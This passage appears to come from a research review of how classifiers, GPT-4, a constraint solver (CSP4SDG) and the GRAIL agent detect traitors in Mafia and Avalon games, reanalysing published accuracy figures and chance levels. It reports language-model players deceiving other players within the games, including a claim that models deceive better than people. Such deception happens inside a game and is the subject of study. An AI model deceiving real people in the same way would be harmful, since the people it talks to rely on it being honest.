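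De Ruiter and Kachergis took 18 of their measures from an earlier review of lying in other settings. Six of the 18 differed significantly between traitors and loyal players, four of them in the opposite direction from the review.

Even whether traitors talk more or less than loyal players varies between Mafia communities. De Ruiter and Kachergis cite an earlier study of 1,192 games on a Chinese website in which traitors wrote less. On Mafiascum, they found no significant difference in words per day. Ibraheem, Gates and colleagues reported in *Investigating the Behavior of Malicious Actors Through the Game of Mafia* that traitors among the Mechanical Turk players talked more, even though talkative players tended to get voted out.

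That complicates the other cues in the Mechanical Turk games. In five games that the 2022 researchers labelled by hand, traitors mentioned other players about twice as often as loyal players did, and proposed eliminating them twice as often. These are totals per player, so some or all of the difference may come from traitors saying more. Loyal players who make many accusations can also be mistaken for traitors. In one validation game, GPT-2 gave its highest probability of being a traitor, 0.98, to a loyal player who kept accusing people.

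The same instability appears outside games. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) reports mostly tiny correlations between verbal cues and deception. For mentions of people, the correlation was −0.08 in one data set and +0.13 in another.

Traitors are hard to identify from text partly because people's writing styles differ whatever their role, so a blunt forum player may look guilty in every game. The Science News article *Lie defectives* describes a separate analysis by Bond and DePaulo, which found that whether people are judged to be liars depends more on how credible they seem than on who is judging. Judges often believe liars who seem credible over honest people who seem shifty.

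Because roles are random, a blunt player is no more likely to be a traitor, so a program can't gain much by recognising individuals. But players differ from one another more than each changes with their role, which makes the effect of the role hard to detect. The natural remedy is to compare players with their own earlier games, which the 2018 classifier didn't do. It also split the data by document, so the same person could appear in both the training and test sets. Borgese, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets*, which includes both Mafia collections, recommend keeping all of a person's texts in either the training set or the test set.

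Role labels also don't identify which statements are lies, because traitors say many true things and loyal players make false accusations in good faith. A classifier that detected every lie would still miss a traitor who told only the truth.

### GPT-4 reads the chat, with and without votes

Yoo and Kim gave GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, transcripts from 15 of the Mechanical Turk games and asked it to name the two traitors. They cut each game off at the end of different days, which made 31 samples. They tested GPT-4 on the unaltered samples, on the samples without the lines announcing votes, and on the votes alone. The table gives the share of samples in which at least one of GPT-4's two suspects was a traitor.

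| Transcript up to | Samples | Chat and votes | Chat without votes | Votes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | 15 | 80% | 47% | 7% |
| Day 3 | 12 | 75% | 83% | 33% |
| Day 4 | 4 | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| All | 31 | 81% | 65% | 23% |

Yoo and Kim put chance at 33%, but their random guesser chose from 12 names even in smaller games. With the real numbers of players, chance is closer to 40%. GPT-4's 65% without the votes is still well above that, so it apparently learned something from the chat. But many of the 31 samples come from the same games, which makes the evidence weaker than it would be from 31 separate games. At day 2, when each game counts once, GPT-4 succeeded without the votes in seven of 15 games, about what guessing would give.

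In the votes-only column, GPT-4 succeeded just once in 15, and a random guesser would do that badly less than 1% of the time. GPT-4 must have been interpreting the votes wrongly, perhaps by suspecting whoever received the most, so its low score doesn't show that the votes contain little evidence. Adding the same votes to the chat raised the day-2 score from 47% to 80%, which suggests that they contain quite a lot. Xu and colleagues' constraint-based program later used the votes in Mafia games directly.

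Players mention their votes in the chat, so the 65% isn't quite a score for words alone. One traitor in the collection typed "I'm going to vote bianca", which gives a reader nearly as much information as the vote itself.

Yoo and Kim also compared GPT-4 with the human players. Given the chat and votes and asked to name one living suspect, GPT-4 picked a traitor in 45% of samples. Loyal players voted for a traitor about 30% of the time (the paper gives both 28.83% and 30.73%). A loyal player choosing at random on the first day of a ten-player game, after one night death, would succeed 25% of the time. The human players therefore did little better than chance, which is consistent with research on lie detection.

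But GPT-4's lead came entirely from later days. At day 2 both scored 33%. By day 4 GPT-4 had 75%, from only four games, while the players had fallen to 15%. Yoo and Kim suggest that people forget earlier messages or give in to the traitors' arguments. Selection also affects the figures, because a game ends as soon as either side wins. A ten-player game with a death every night and every day reaches day 4 only if the loyal players have voted out exactly one of the two traitors, since they lose after day 3 if they have voted out neither and win as soon as they have voted out both. The day-4 figures come from this unusual subset of games, so they can't show that people get worse at guessing as a game goes on.

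### Have newer models changed the picture?

The 2022 scores are out of date. Yoo and Kim retrained the BERT classifier that reads messages in context and compared it with GPT-4 on the same transcripts. The classifier identified at least one traitor in 56% of the samples, and GPT-4 did so in 81%. Both programs had access to the votes, so GPT-4's advantage came from better reading of the whole game.

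*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) later reported a lower figure. It tested GPT-4-Turbo on transcripts from 28 of the 44 games, with votes included. The model named at least one traitor in 59% of samples (chance was 40%) and both in 13% (chance was under 3%). After the first day it scored 46%, barely above chance. GPT-4-Turbo is several generations old, so these results don't show what a current model could do. A new test would need to rule out that the model had seen the transcripts in training, since they have been public for years.

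Kao and colleagues ran the same detector on 35 games played entirely by GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, and it identified at least one traitor in 52% of samples, six points less than in the human games. They conclude that language models deceive better than people. But the difference is less than one standard error, even if every sample is treated as independent. The model players also wrote about 110 words per message, compared with six for the humans, so the detector may have been worse at classifying that kind of text.

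*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) tests newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1, in a small version of Mafia. It scores detection by games won, so the score depends on how well the other players argue as well as on finding the traitor. In one published game, the detective had learned who the traitor was, but the deciding player was persuaded to have the detective arrested instead.

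Larger models have improved lie detection less than one might expect. Loconte and colleagues combined results from 3,653 text classifiers across 25 years of research and estimated an accuracy of 74.4% on balanced data. Large language models did about one percentage point worse than simple statistical models, mostly when researchers had only prompted them and not trained them for the task. The database searches date from March 2025, so the analysis doesn't cover newer models. The most common subject was fake reviews, and unlike Mafia players, the people who write them don't have to answer questions from a suspicious group. Testing a classifier on a different data set lowered its accuracy by nearly five points on average, and in some studies a change of subject reduced it to chance.

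## Constraint solver versus language model on the same games

GPT-4 found very few traitors when Yoo and Kim showed it only the votes from Mafia games. Avalon should be a fairer test of action evidence because its record is longer and includes failed missions. In *Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon*, Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) collected human games with the chat and the full record, and asked language models to name the roles. Xu and colleagues later ran their program CSP4SDG, which leaves the deduction to a conventional solver, on the same games and compared its accuracy with a language model's.

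### Twenty recorded games

The collection has 20 six-player games among 30 people. Merlin, Percival and two Loyal Servants (loyal players with no special knowledge) faced two traitors, Morgana and the Assassin. Players typed in turn and were told not to communicate in any other way, so the transcripts should contain nearly everything they said to one another. The games lasted 72 minutes on average and produced 2,384 messages in total, or about 119 per game, compared with 49 per game in the Mechanical Turk Mafia games. The loyal side won seven games and the traitors won 13, nine of them because the Assassin correctly named Merlin.

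At the start of a game, actions and words may both provide almost no evidence. In the first round of one game, player 2 proposed a team of players 2 and 3 and claimed to be good. Player 3 agreed and claimed the same. Nobody objected, all six players voted yes, and the mission succeeded, but a traitor could have said or done any of this.

Stepputtis and colleagues tested three language models on six of the games. They gave each model the chat alone, the record alone (teams, votes by name and mission results), or both, and asked it to label every player as good, evil or Merlin. The table shows the F1 score for finding traitors when the model had the whole game so far. F1 combines the share of accused players who were traitors with the share of traitors who were accused.

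| What the model read | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 (13B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Record only | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Chat and record | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.22 |

Random guessing scores 0.34. People who had not played in these games, but read both the chat and the record, scored 0.72.

GPT-4 seems to have learned a good deal from the words and nothing from the actions. The record included every failed mission, so GPT-4 scored no better than chance because it failed to use the evidence it had, much as in Yoo and Kim's votes-only test. As with the Mafia transcripts, the chat-only score doesn't reflect words alone.

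Stepputtis and colleagues argue that a model reads the chat better when it also has the record, citing the fact that the best score came from using both. For GPT-4 the improvement is only 0.03, on six games with 12 traitors in total. They ran each model ten times per game, which averages out the model's randomness but doesn't make up for having so few games. When GPT-4 instead read one round at a time and carried its earlier guesses forward, adding the record lowered its score from 0.48 to 0.46.

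### Turning a game into constraints

CSP4SDG uses a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, only to translate the transcript into four classes of standard statements, one mission at a time. A solver then applies these statements to every possible assignment of roles. (CSP stands for "constraint satisfaction problem", the task of finding the solutions that meet a list of conditions.)

| Class | Examples from Avalon | Effect on the role assignments |
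|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The Assassin names Merlin correctly | Removes any that give those two players other roles |
| Phenomenon | A mission has two fail cards | Removes any with fewer than two traitors on the team |
| Assertion | "I am Percival", "X is evil" | Multiplies the score of those in which the claim is true by 10,000 |
| Hypothesis | A voiced suspicion, a vote, a proposed team | Adds between 0.1 and 0.5 where the opinion is correct |

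The first two classes are hard constraints, and the solver applies them before it scores anything. There are 360 ways to deal the roles in these games: 15 possible pairs of traitors, two ways to choose which of the pair is the Assassin, and 12 ways to place Merlin and Percival among the other four players. If players 1 and 2 go on a mission and one fail card is played, the six pairs that include neither of them become impossible. That leaves nine pairs and 216 assignments.

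Pruning depends on an accurate log. Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) converted the same 20 games for the experiments in *AVCORP* and found one whose log shows four loyal players failing a mission, which the rules don't allow. The chat mentions a new proposal that the log lacks, so the log probably has the wrong team. A solver that used this entry would permanently delete the true assignment. Xu and colleagues checked by hand that every hard constraint matched the logs, but this can't catch a mistake in the log itself.

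### Scoring what remains

The solver gives each surviving assignment a score:

score = 10,000^k × (1 + sum of the weights of the hypotheses it makes true)

Here *k* is the number of assertions that are true under the assignment. Dividing each score by the total gives a probability.

Suppose player 3 voices a mild suspicion of player 1, with a weight of 0.2, after the failed mission of players 1 and 2. Player 4 then proposes a team of players 4, 5 and 6. The solver treats a proposal as the opinion, with a weight of 0.5, that everyone on the team is loyal. The 24 ways of assigning the detailed roles to a given pair all score the same, so only the pairs need to be compared.

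| Possible traitors | Player 1 is a traitor (+0.2) | 4, 5 and 6 are loyal (+0.5) | Score of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, {1,3} | Yes | Yes | 1.7 |
| {1,4}, {1,5}, {1,6} | Yes | No | 1.2 |
| {2,3} | No | Yes | 1.5 |
| {2,4}, {2,5}, {2,6} | No | No | 1.0 |

The nine scores add up to 11.5. Pairs that include player 1 account for 7.0 of that total, so the probability that player 1 is a traitor is 0.61, up from 0.56 after the failed mission alone. Player 4's probability falls from 0.22 to 0.19. These changes should be small, because a traitor could easily have voiced the same suspicion and made the same proposal.

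Suppose player 3 says flatly that player 1 is evil. This is an assertion, so each pair containing player 1 gets a factor of 10,000 instead of the extra 0.2, and player 1's probability of being evil rises to 0.9999. The formula does not depend on who is speaking, so the solver produces this same probability even if player 3 is a traitor and player 1 is loyal.

Suppose player 1 replies that player 3 is evil. Both claims are true if players 1 and 3 are the traitors, so the pair {1,3} gets the factor of 10,000 twice. The published formula then gives a probability of 0.9996 that both players are traitors. But in a real game, two players who accuse each other are often a traitor and the loyal player who caught them.

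Xu and colleagues prove that treating assertions this way gives probabilities within 1/10,000 of those from treating them as hard constraints. Their proof requires every assertion to be true, which is hard to guarantee when players lie. Applying Bayes' rule to accusations, as DeepRole does to moves, would take account of who was making them.

The CSP4SDG formula treats votes as opinions too. A yes vote adds 0.1 to assignments in which the person voted for is loyal, whatever the voter's role in them, so a traitor who approves a partner only makes the partner look better. A vote is also evidence about the voter, and DeepRole relies heavily on this.

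### Weighting by information gain

Instead of fixed weights, the solver can set the weight of each hypothesis *h* by its information gain:

weight(h) = H(before) − H(after h), where H = −Σ p log p

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is larger when probability is spread over more possibilities. *h* has a large gain if it would remove much of this uncertainty.

In the example, player 1 is a traitor in 120 of the 216 surviving assignments, and player 4 is a traitor in 48. If "after h" means keeping only the assignments that fit *h*, accusing player 1 has a gain of log₂(216/120) = 0.85 bits, and accusing player 4 has a gain of log₂(216/48) = 2.17 bits. The accusation against player 4 therefore gets about two and a half times the weight, although the failed mission makes it less likely to be right.

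Information gain therefore measures how much an observer would learn from a statement if it were true, and not whether it is true. Xu and colleagues say that the method automatically gives less weight to noisy chatter, but on this reading a wild accusation can outweigh a sensible one.

On the Avalon transcripts, information-gain weights and fixed weights gave almost the same accuracy. Xu and colleagues also tried 12 combinations of fixed weights, and raising the larger weight from 0.3 to 0.9 left every reported figure unchanged to four decimal places. Apparently, hardly any hypothesis in those transcripts used the larger weight.

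### What the scores mean in Avalon

The main results below are for an observer with only public information. They exclude two Avalon and two Mafia games in which a loyal player lied about their own role. Marginal accuracy is based on the probabilities given to the true roles, and best-guess (MAP) accuracy is based only on the most probable assignment.

| Method | Avalon, marginal | Avalon, best guess | Mafia, marginal | Mafia, best guess |
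|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraints only | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| With assertions | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| With assertions and hypotheses | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Language model, whole chat and events | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Language model given the solver's answer | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Chance, as published | 0.27 | | 0.68 | |

The published chance level for Avalon, 0.27, seems too high, and it makes the hard constraints look barely better than chance. An observer who knows only which roles are in the game should give each of the four unique roles a probability of 1/6 and "servant" a probability of 2/6, which scores (4 × 1/6 + 2 × 2/6) / 6 = 0.22. Hard constraints would then improve on chance by about six points.

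Some of those six points may come from the end of the game. Xu and colleagues plot the assassination as a sixth round, and accuracy rises sharply there because a correct guess reveals both Merlin and the Assassin. If the averages in the table include this round, it could account for up to three of the points, since the Assassin guessed correctly in nearly half the games.

The scores in this table are also on an unusual scale, because the target is each player's exact role. An observer who knew for certain who both traitors were, but nothing else, would score only 0.42, while one who knew only which player was Percival would score 0.40. A program can therefore score nearly as well by identifying Percival, who is loyal, as by identifying both traitors.

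That matters for the effect of assertions, which raise marginal accuracy from 0.28 to 0.33. Assertions in Avalon all come from dialogue, so this gain is the experiment's clearest sign that dialogue helps. But a typical assertion is "I am Percival", and believing it when it's true improves the score far more by identifying the player's role than by clearing that player of suspicion. The gain could therefore reflect much less progress on finding traitors than it seems to.

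Leaving out the two games in which a loyal player lied also favours a method that treats players' statements as true. In those two games, which are too few to generalise from, using assertions raised marginal accuracy from 0.23 to 0.28 but lowered best-guess accuracy from 0.05 to zero.

Hypotheses add just one further point, to 0.34. They include votes and proposals as well as spoken suspicions, so this result can't be credited to either actions or words. The significance tests that Xu and colleagues report compare the full solver with the language model, so they don't show whether each added class of constraint made a reliable difference.

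The solver scores much higher when it has a player's private knowledge, but the correct chance levels are also much higher. With Merlin's knowledge and hard constraints, it scores 0.63, well above the published chance level of 0.40. However, Merlin already knows their own role and who the two traitors are, which raises the chance level to 0.61.

An ordinary servant's view would be the most useful for judging traitor detection. From that view, the solver scores 0.56 using hard constraints, against a chance level of 0.33. That is suspiciously high, since the same method scores only 0.39 for servants in a much larger collection of six-player games. A solver given both servants' identities would start at 0.50, which would explain the result, but Xu and colleagues describe a setup in which servants get no such information.

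### Why did best guesses get worse in Mafia?

On the Mechanical Turk Mafia games, hypotheses improve marginal accuracy from 0.70 to 0.73 but cut best-guess accuracy from 0.90 to 0.76. The 0.90 is the unusual figure, so the drop does not necessarily show that votes and suspicions mislead the solver.

When the solver has only hard constraints, every surviving assignment gets the same score, so they all tie for "most probable". Picking one at random would, on average, match the marginal accuracy of 0.70. The other 20 points can only come from how the program breaks ties.

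In a ten-player game with two traitors, a score of 0.90 would mean finding an average of 1.5 traitors from little more than a list of the night's victims. Xu and colleagues note that the only randomness in their runs comes from the order of the files. If the files tended to list traitors in the same positions, always choosing the first of the tied assignments could produce a similar score by accident.

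Once the hypotheses break the ties, the best guess depends on evidence from the game. Its accuracy of 0.76 is better than the 0.68 expected by chance, and corresponds to finding an average of about 0.8 of the two traitors per game instead of 0.4. On this interpretation, votes and suspicions also help in Mafia, though it's again impossible to say which of the two is responsible.

### Thousands of games without a transcript

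AvalonLogs is the only one of the three collections that gives the solver no dialogue. It records the missions, proposals and votes from 12,699 games with five to ten players. WhoaWhoa explains in *Avalon* that the games come from a site where friends play in person or by videoconference. The players certainly talked before voting, but the logs don't include what they said.

Xu and colleagues tested one randomly chosen mission from each game. The table gives marginal accuracy for an outside observer.

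| Players | Hard constraints | With votes and proposals | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.278 | 0.258 | 0.272 |
| 6 | 0.290 | 0.326 | 0.283 |
| 7 | 0.240 | 0.243 | 0.237 |
| 8 | 0.256 | 0.244 | 0.253 |
| 9 | 0.302 | 0.360 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 0.256 | 0.240 | 0.248 |

The conference paper includes only the six- and nine-player games, where adding votes and proposals raises accuracy by 3.6 points with six players and 5.8 with nine. The extended version includes all six game sizes. Adding votes and proposals barely changes accuracy with seven players and lowers it with five, eight and ten. The average gain across the six sizes, weighted equally, is 0.8 points. The description of these gains as "consistent" doesn't fit the table.

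It is also unclear how far these scores are above chance, because Xu and colleagues give no chance level for AvalonLogs and the roles vary from game to game. For example, about 8% of the games have no Merlin. A six-player game with the roles from the Stepputtis collection has a chance level of 0.22, but one with Merlin, the Assassin, one plain traitor and three servants has a chance level of 0.33. The best available substitute for a chance level may be the language model's scores, which Xu and colleagues describe as close to what the role frequencies alone would give. Hard constraints beat those scores by less than one point for most sizes.

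Hard constraints are likely to be weak here because a randomly chosen mission is often an early one, and the record may not yet contain a failure. Even a late failure can't distinguish Percival from a servant.

Adding votes gave mixed results and made the solver less accurate in three of the six game sizes. If votes contained no useful information, adding them should have left accuracy roughly unchanged. The solver probably did worse because it treats each vote as a sincere opinion about the team, even though traitors cast two of the six votes in a six-player game and have a strong incentive to approve one another. DeepRole accounts for the voter's role, and its beliefs improved as it processed human games. The AvalonLogs results therefore show only what one crude way of interpreting votes can recover, and a better model of voting might recover considerably more from the same logs.

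### A language model below chance

Weak deduction alone cannot explain the language model's score of 0.14 in Avalon. These games have five role names, so giving each a probability of 20% would score 0.20 without any deduction. To score lower, the model must either be confidently wrong much of the time or produce incomplete or badly formed probabilities.

The second explanation looks likely for at least part of the gap. When Xu and colleagues included the solver's probabilities in the prompt, the model could have scored 0.34 by copying them, but it scored only 0.19. On AvalonLogs, where the prompt had no dialogue, a model with the solver's help came within 0.002 of the solver's hard-constraint score at every size. The model could evidently copy a table of probabilities when it didn't also have to read a long conversation. It is not clear from the scores whether the conversation misled the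 model or disrupted its output.

Xu and colleagues argue that the difficulty is conceptual and that larger models won't remove it. They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-v3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on the Avalon transcripts. All five scored between 0.14 and 0.16 alone and 0.19 with the solver's help. Such similar scores from different models could mean that they share a limitation in reasoning, but a fault in the shared prompt or in the processing of the answers would also produce them.

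Other results from the same transcripts favour the prompt as an explanation. In tests by Stepputtis and colleagues, GPT-4, an older model, identified traitors much more often than chance, though on only six games and without having to name every role. Saad and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to name both traitors from a servant's point of view at the end of each game. With a brief prompt, it named the right pair in one game out of 20, compared with two expected from random guessing. With a prompt that explained how to weigh the evidence and gave a fuller record, it named the right pair in eight.

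The models that Xu and colleagues tested are also out of date. In *AVCORP*, four leading models from 2026 named the correct pair in 48–72% of 25 computer-generated games, compared with 17% by chance. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports that further training made several families of models better at identifying hidden teams in Avalon and Werewolf. The experiment therefore shows the solver's lead only over older models given one particular prompt.

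### How much do actions and dialogue add?

Xu and colleagues describe missions and votes as solid but limited evidence, and argue that dialogue adds more once a program has turned it into constraints.

"Bounded" is certainly right for exact roles, and probably right for mission results as a way of finding traitors. Saad and colleagues generated 250 five-player games, and a loyal player could identify both traitors for certain from mission results alone in only 12 of them. Those games had artificial mission results, so the rate among human players may differ. "Solid" fits the hard constraints better than it fits the votes, which made the solver less accurate at half the group sizes in AvalonLogs, at least with this method of reading them.

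The main evidence that dialogue adds more is the five-point gain from assertions, which comes from about 19 games and partly reflects players naming their own roles. Xu and colleagues also note that the solver gains more on the Avalon transcripts than on AvalonLogs, about six points compared with 3.6 for six players. But the transcripts come from different players and a fixed set of roles, and the solver was scored after every round instead of once per game, so dialogue may not be the cause of the difference.

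A more direct test would run the solver on the Avalon transcripts with votes but no speech, and then with speech but no votes. This should be easy, because CSP4SDG already creates the vote hypotheses from lines in the game log by a fixed rule. Scoring only whether each player is loyal or a traitor would stop Percival's claims from dominating the result. The test could also use *InMind* (2025), which contains 30 six-player Avalon games played by voice in Mandarin, although one player took part in 25 of them and watched the other five.

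## GRAIL: one agent tested with and without the discussion

Xu and colleagues' results don't separate what players did from what they said. In GRAIL (Graph Reasoning Agent Informed through Language), one part of the program reads the game record and another reads the chat, which makes the two easier to separate. Rahimirad and colleagues built GRAIL, tested each part alone, and then had the whole agent play against people.

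GRAIL always plays on the loyal side in a six-player version of Avalon with four loyal players, two traitors and no special roles. Without an Assassin, the loyal side wins as soon as three missions succeed.

### What the program takes from the record

For each mission, GRAIL stores who was on the team, which players voted for it and whether it succeeded. A team needs at least four approvals out of six, so there are 22 possible lists of approvers, and GRAIL gives each one its own code.

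However, GRAIL leaves out much of the game record. It stores only the team that was finally approved, so if a player voted against three harmless teams before that, those votes are lost. It also omits who proposed the team and how many fail cards turned up. DeepRole, by comparison, updates its beliefs after every proposal and vote.

A small neural network converts this record into the probability that a given player is a traitor. Rahimirad and colleagues trained it on 104,423 games without any chat, nearly all from ProAvalon and the rest from AvalonLogs. They blanked out the later missions in some training examples so that the network would learn to make predictions for unfinished games. They also rotated the seating so that it couldn't learn to associate a particular seat with being a traitor.

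The network is only moderately accurate. Its F1 score on games outside the training set levelled off at 0.61, and 2,500 to 5,000 training games were enough to get close to that. A program that labelled every player a traitor would score 0.50, since a third of the players are traitors. The network's accuracy may be limited partly because the examples include games with only one completed mission.

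Conversation had already influenced the votes in these logs, as it had in DeepRole's games with people. Most of the AvalonLogs games also had a Merlin, whose votes reflect inside knowledge that no loyal player has in GRAIL's version.

### Exactly two traitors

The network estimates each player's probability of being a traitor separately, so it might rate three players as probable traitors in a game that has only two. GRAIL uses a factor graph to reconcile these estimates. The graph links unknown quantities (here, the six roles) to functions, called factors, that score combinations of their values. Each player has a factor containing the network's probability for that player. One more factor covers all six roles and equals 1 if exactly two players are traitors and 0 otherwise.

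The score of a full role assignment is the product of all the factors. To judge player *j*, GRAIL compares the best assignment in which *j* is a traitor with the best in which *j* is loyal:

belief about *j* = best score with *j* a traitor / (best score with *j* a traitor + best score with *j* loyal)

This is max-product inference. Bayes' rule would instead add up the scores of all the assignments on each side, so GRAIL's beliefs closely approximate probabilities.

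Suppose GRAIL is player 6 and the network assigns the other five players the invented probabilities in the second column below. The last column shows how they change if the language model then finds player 3's messages suspicious.

| Player | Network alone | With exactly two traitors | After suspicion of player 3's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
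| 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Player 3 drops from 0.50 to 0.40 because players 1 and 2 are stronger suspects and there are only two traitors. The best pair that includes player 3 is {1,3}, which scores two-thirds as much as {1,2}.

GRAIL's moves follow from these beliefs by a fixed rule. As leader, it proposes the players it trusts most. As a voter, it always approves the first team of the game, and it approves a later team only if its belief about every member is below 0.5.

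### The puzzle about Eve

Rahimirad and colleagues use the puzzle about Eve to show why they didn't leave the deduction to a language model. Two of the five players in that game are traitors. Alice and Bob's mission fails, and so does Carol and Dave's, so each pair includes one traitor and Eve is loyal. In the full puzzle, each traitor has a 70% chance of failing a mission, and the task is to work out how likely each player is to be a traitor.

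Four pairs remain possible, each combining Alice or Bob with Carol or Dave. Each pair makes both missions fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the 70% doesn't favour any of them. Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave each appear in two of the four pairs, so each has a 0.5 probability of being a traitor.

The wrong answer that the paper prints gives each of the five players a 0.5 probability of being a traitor. That is correct for everyone except Eve, who is innocent, but it adds up to 2.5 traitors in a game that has two. The two versions of DeepSeek-R1 that missed Eve's innocence, both from early 2025, had 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models solved the puzzle.

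GRAIL's own graph doesn't guarantee this deduction either, because it has no factor requiring a failed mission to include a traitor. The network has to learn from the logs that people in Eve's position are never traitors. It probably can, since the same situation arises in six-player games when the first two teams don't overlap and both fail. Even then, the graph would allow Alice and Bob to be the two traitors. A solver like CSP4SDG would rule out that pair, because Carol and Dave's mission failed and so at least one of them must be a traitor.

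### What the language model contributes

The language model reads the current round's messages along with GRAIL's existing beliefs. For each player, it answers only whether suspicion should increase, decrease or stay the same. Rahimirad and colleagues avoided asking for probabilities because language models often handle numbers badly. The program turns the answer into a prior, the probability it assigns before considering the record:

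- 0.5 + β for "increase"
- 0.5 − β for "decrease"
- 0.5 for "same"

β controls how much the talk counts. It starts near zero and grows during the game, so early talk has little effect. If the prior multiplies the scores, an "increase" at β = 0.05 raises the odds that a player is a traitor by a factor of 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2. At β = 0.25, the highest value in the paper's tests, the factor is 3.

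The last column of the earlier table uses β = 0.2. One "increase" for player 3 raises that player's value from 0.40 to 0.61 and lowers player 2's from 0.60 to 0.39. GRAIL would then accept player 2 on a team, even though the language model found nothing new in player 2's messages.

This arrangement discards a lot of the information a conversation could provide. A near-confession and an odd turn of phrase both count as "increase". The prompt contains only the current round's chat, so the model can't compare a player's story in round four with their story in round one. In the published formula, an answer of "same" also resets the prior to 0.5, which removes whatever the previous round's talk added. Some of that information may survive indirectly, because the model sees GRAIL's earlier beliefs.

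### Removing one half at a time

Rahimirad and colleagues compared the full agent with two reduced versions. Graph Only fixes β at zero, so the chat has no effect on its beliefs. LLM Only drops the network and the graph and uses the language model's prior as its belief. Both still speak during the game. Each version played 40 games with each of three sizes of Llama 3.1, against traitors that were also programs.

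The table gives the loyal side's win rate, with an F1 score for the agents' beliefs in brackets. The figures come from the chart in the paper's 2025 version.

| Version | 405 billion parameters | 70 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GRAIL | 98% (0.86) | 72% (0.75) | 78% (0.85) |
| Graph Only | 60% (0.80) | 60% (0.79) | 62% (0.79) |
| LLM Only | 42% (0.77) | 18% (0.74) | 2% (0.52) |

With the smallest model, Graph Only's win rate is 75% in the paper's text but 62% in its chart. Either figure fits the description of the graph as a "performance floor", because Graph Only does about equally well whichever model supplies its conversation. LLM Only won just one of its 40 games with the smallest model.

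The full agent did best at every model size. Across the three sizes, it won 99 of 120 games and Graph Only won 73, a gap far too large to attribute to luck. But the lead is convincing on its own only with the largest model. With the other two, it is less than 1.5 standard errors.

With the largest model, Graph Only leads LLM Only by 17.5 points, or about 1.6 standard errors, and their belief scores are almost equal at 0.80 and 0.77. These results alone are weak evidence that actions identify traitors much better than talk does.

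### More wins than better beliefs can explain

The belief scores also make it harder to credit the extra wins to better detection. With the largest model, adding the chat raised the win rate by about 38 points but the F1 score by only 0.06. With the middle-sized model, the win rate rose while the F1 score fell.

For a more controlled comparison, Rahimirad and colleagues recalculated the beliefs for games already played, using different values of β. As β rose from 0.05 to 0.25, the score stayed between 0.88 and 0.90 with the largest model's judgements but fell from 0.89 to 0.76 with the smallest model's judgements. Giving the talk more weight therefore did little for accuracy with a strong model and reduced it with a weak one. The comparison doesn't include β = 0, so it doesn't show how much a slight influence from the chat helped.

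The voting rule may explain the extra wins. A small change in belief can move a player across the 0.5 threshold, as it did for player 2 in the example. If both traitors vote against a harmless team, all four loyal players must approve it for it to pass, and on a four-person mission each of them must trust the other three. Judging a few doubtful cases correctly could therefore decide many games without changing the average score much.

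In games that lasted all five rounds, GRAIL's beliefs became confident and accurate by round three with the language prior, but only in round four or five without it. The 2025 version of this comparison used 13 games. Identifying the traitors a round or two earlier could help a lot, because three failed missions lose the game.

### The talk had the weaker reader

The gap between Graph Only and LLM Only also reflects how much work went into each half. The action side used a network trained on more than 100,000 games, while the dialogue side used a general-purpose language model that had no training for the task and was given one prompt with three possible answers. Removing the graph also removed the information that there are exactly two traitors.

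LLM Only may have had an even more basic problem. Its belief about a player is exactly 0.5 whenever the language model answers "same", but under GRAIL's rule an agent approves a team only if every belief is below 0.5. The prompt describes "same" as the safer answer when evidence is lacking. If the program applied the published rule unchanged, an agent that often answered "same" would repeatedly reject teams, and the traitors win after five rejections in a row. It could lose nearly every game this way without being badly wrong about anyone. It could even earn a decent F1 score if that score, like the one based on votes, rewards an agent for rejecting teams, since most teams contain a traitor. The paper doesn't separate defeats caused by failed missions from those caused by rejected teams.

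Using a smaller model also made the discussion less accurate. Rahimirad and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check the loyal agents' messages for false statements about the game, and it agreed with human judgments on 95 of 100 test messages. It found false statements in 9% of GRAIL's messages with the largest Llama model and 25% with the smallest. A loyal agent that misstates who was on a failed mission looks very much like a liar. LLM Only therefore fell from 42% to 2% both because the smaller model was worse at interpreting messages and because the messages were more confusing.

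LLM Only did not work from words alone either, because its prompt listed the earlier teams and their results, and the chat log included system messages announcing the votes. Without that information it might have done even worse, so the two errors bias the comparison in opposite directions.

The traitors' actions were unusually good evidence because their prompt instructed them to fail missions unless they had a compelling reason not to. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), a study of language models playing repeated games of Avalon, only instructs traitors to choose success or fail "strategically".

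How often traitors play fail could make a large difference to what GRAIL can infer from a mission. Suppose GRAIL is player 6, and players 1 and 2 complete the first mission successfully. Before the mission, each of them is a traitor with probability 0.40. If traitors always play fail, both are now certainly loyal. If traitors play success half the time, the probability falls only to 0.28. GRAIL's network learned from human games, so it can't take full advantage of traitors who always play fail, but such traitors still give it more failed missions as evidence.

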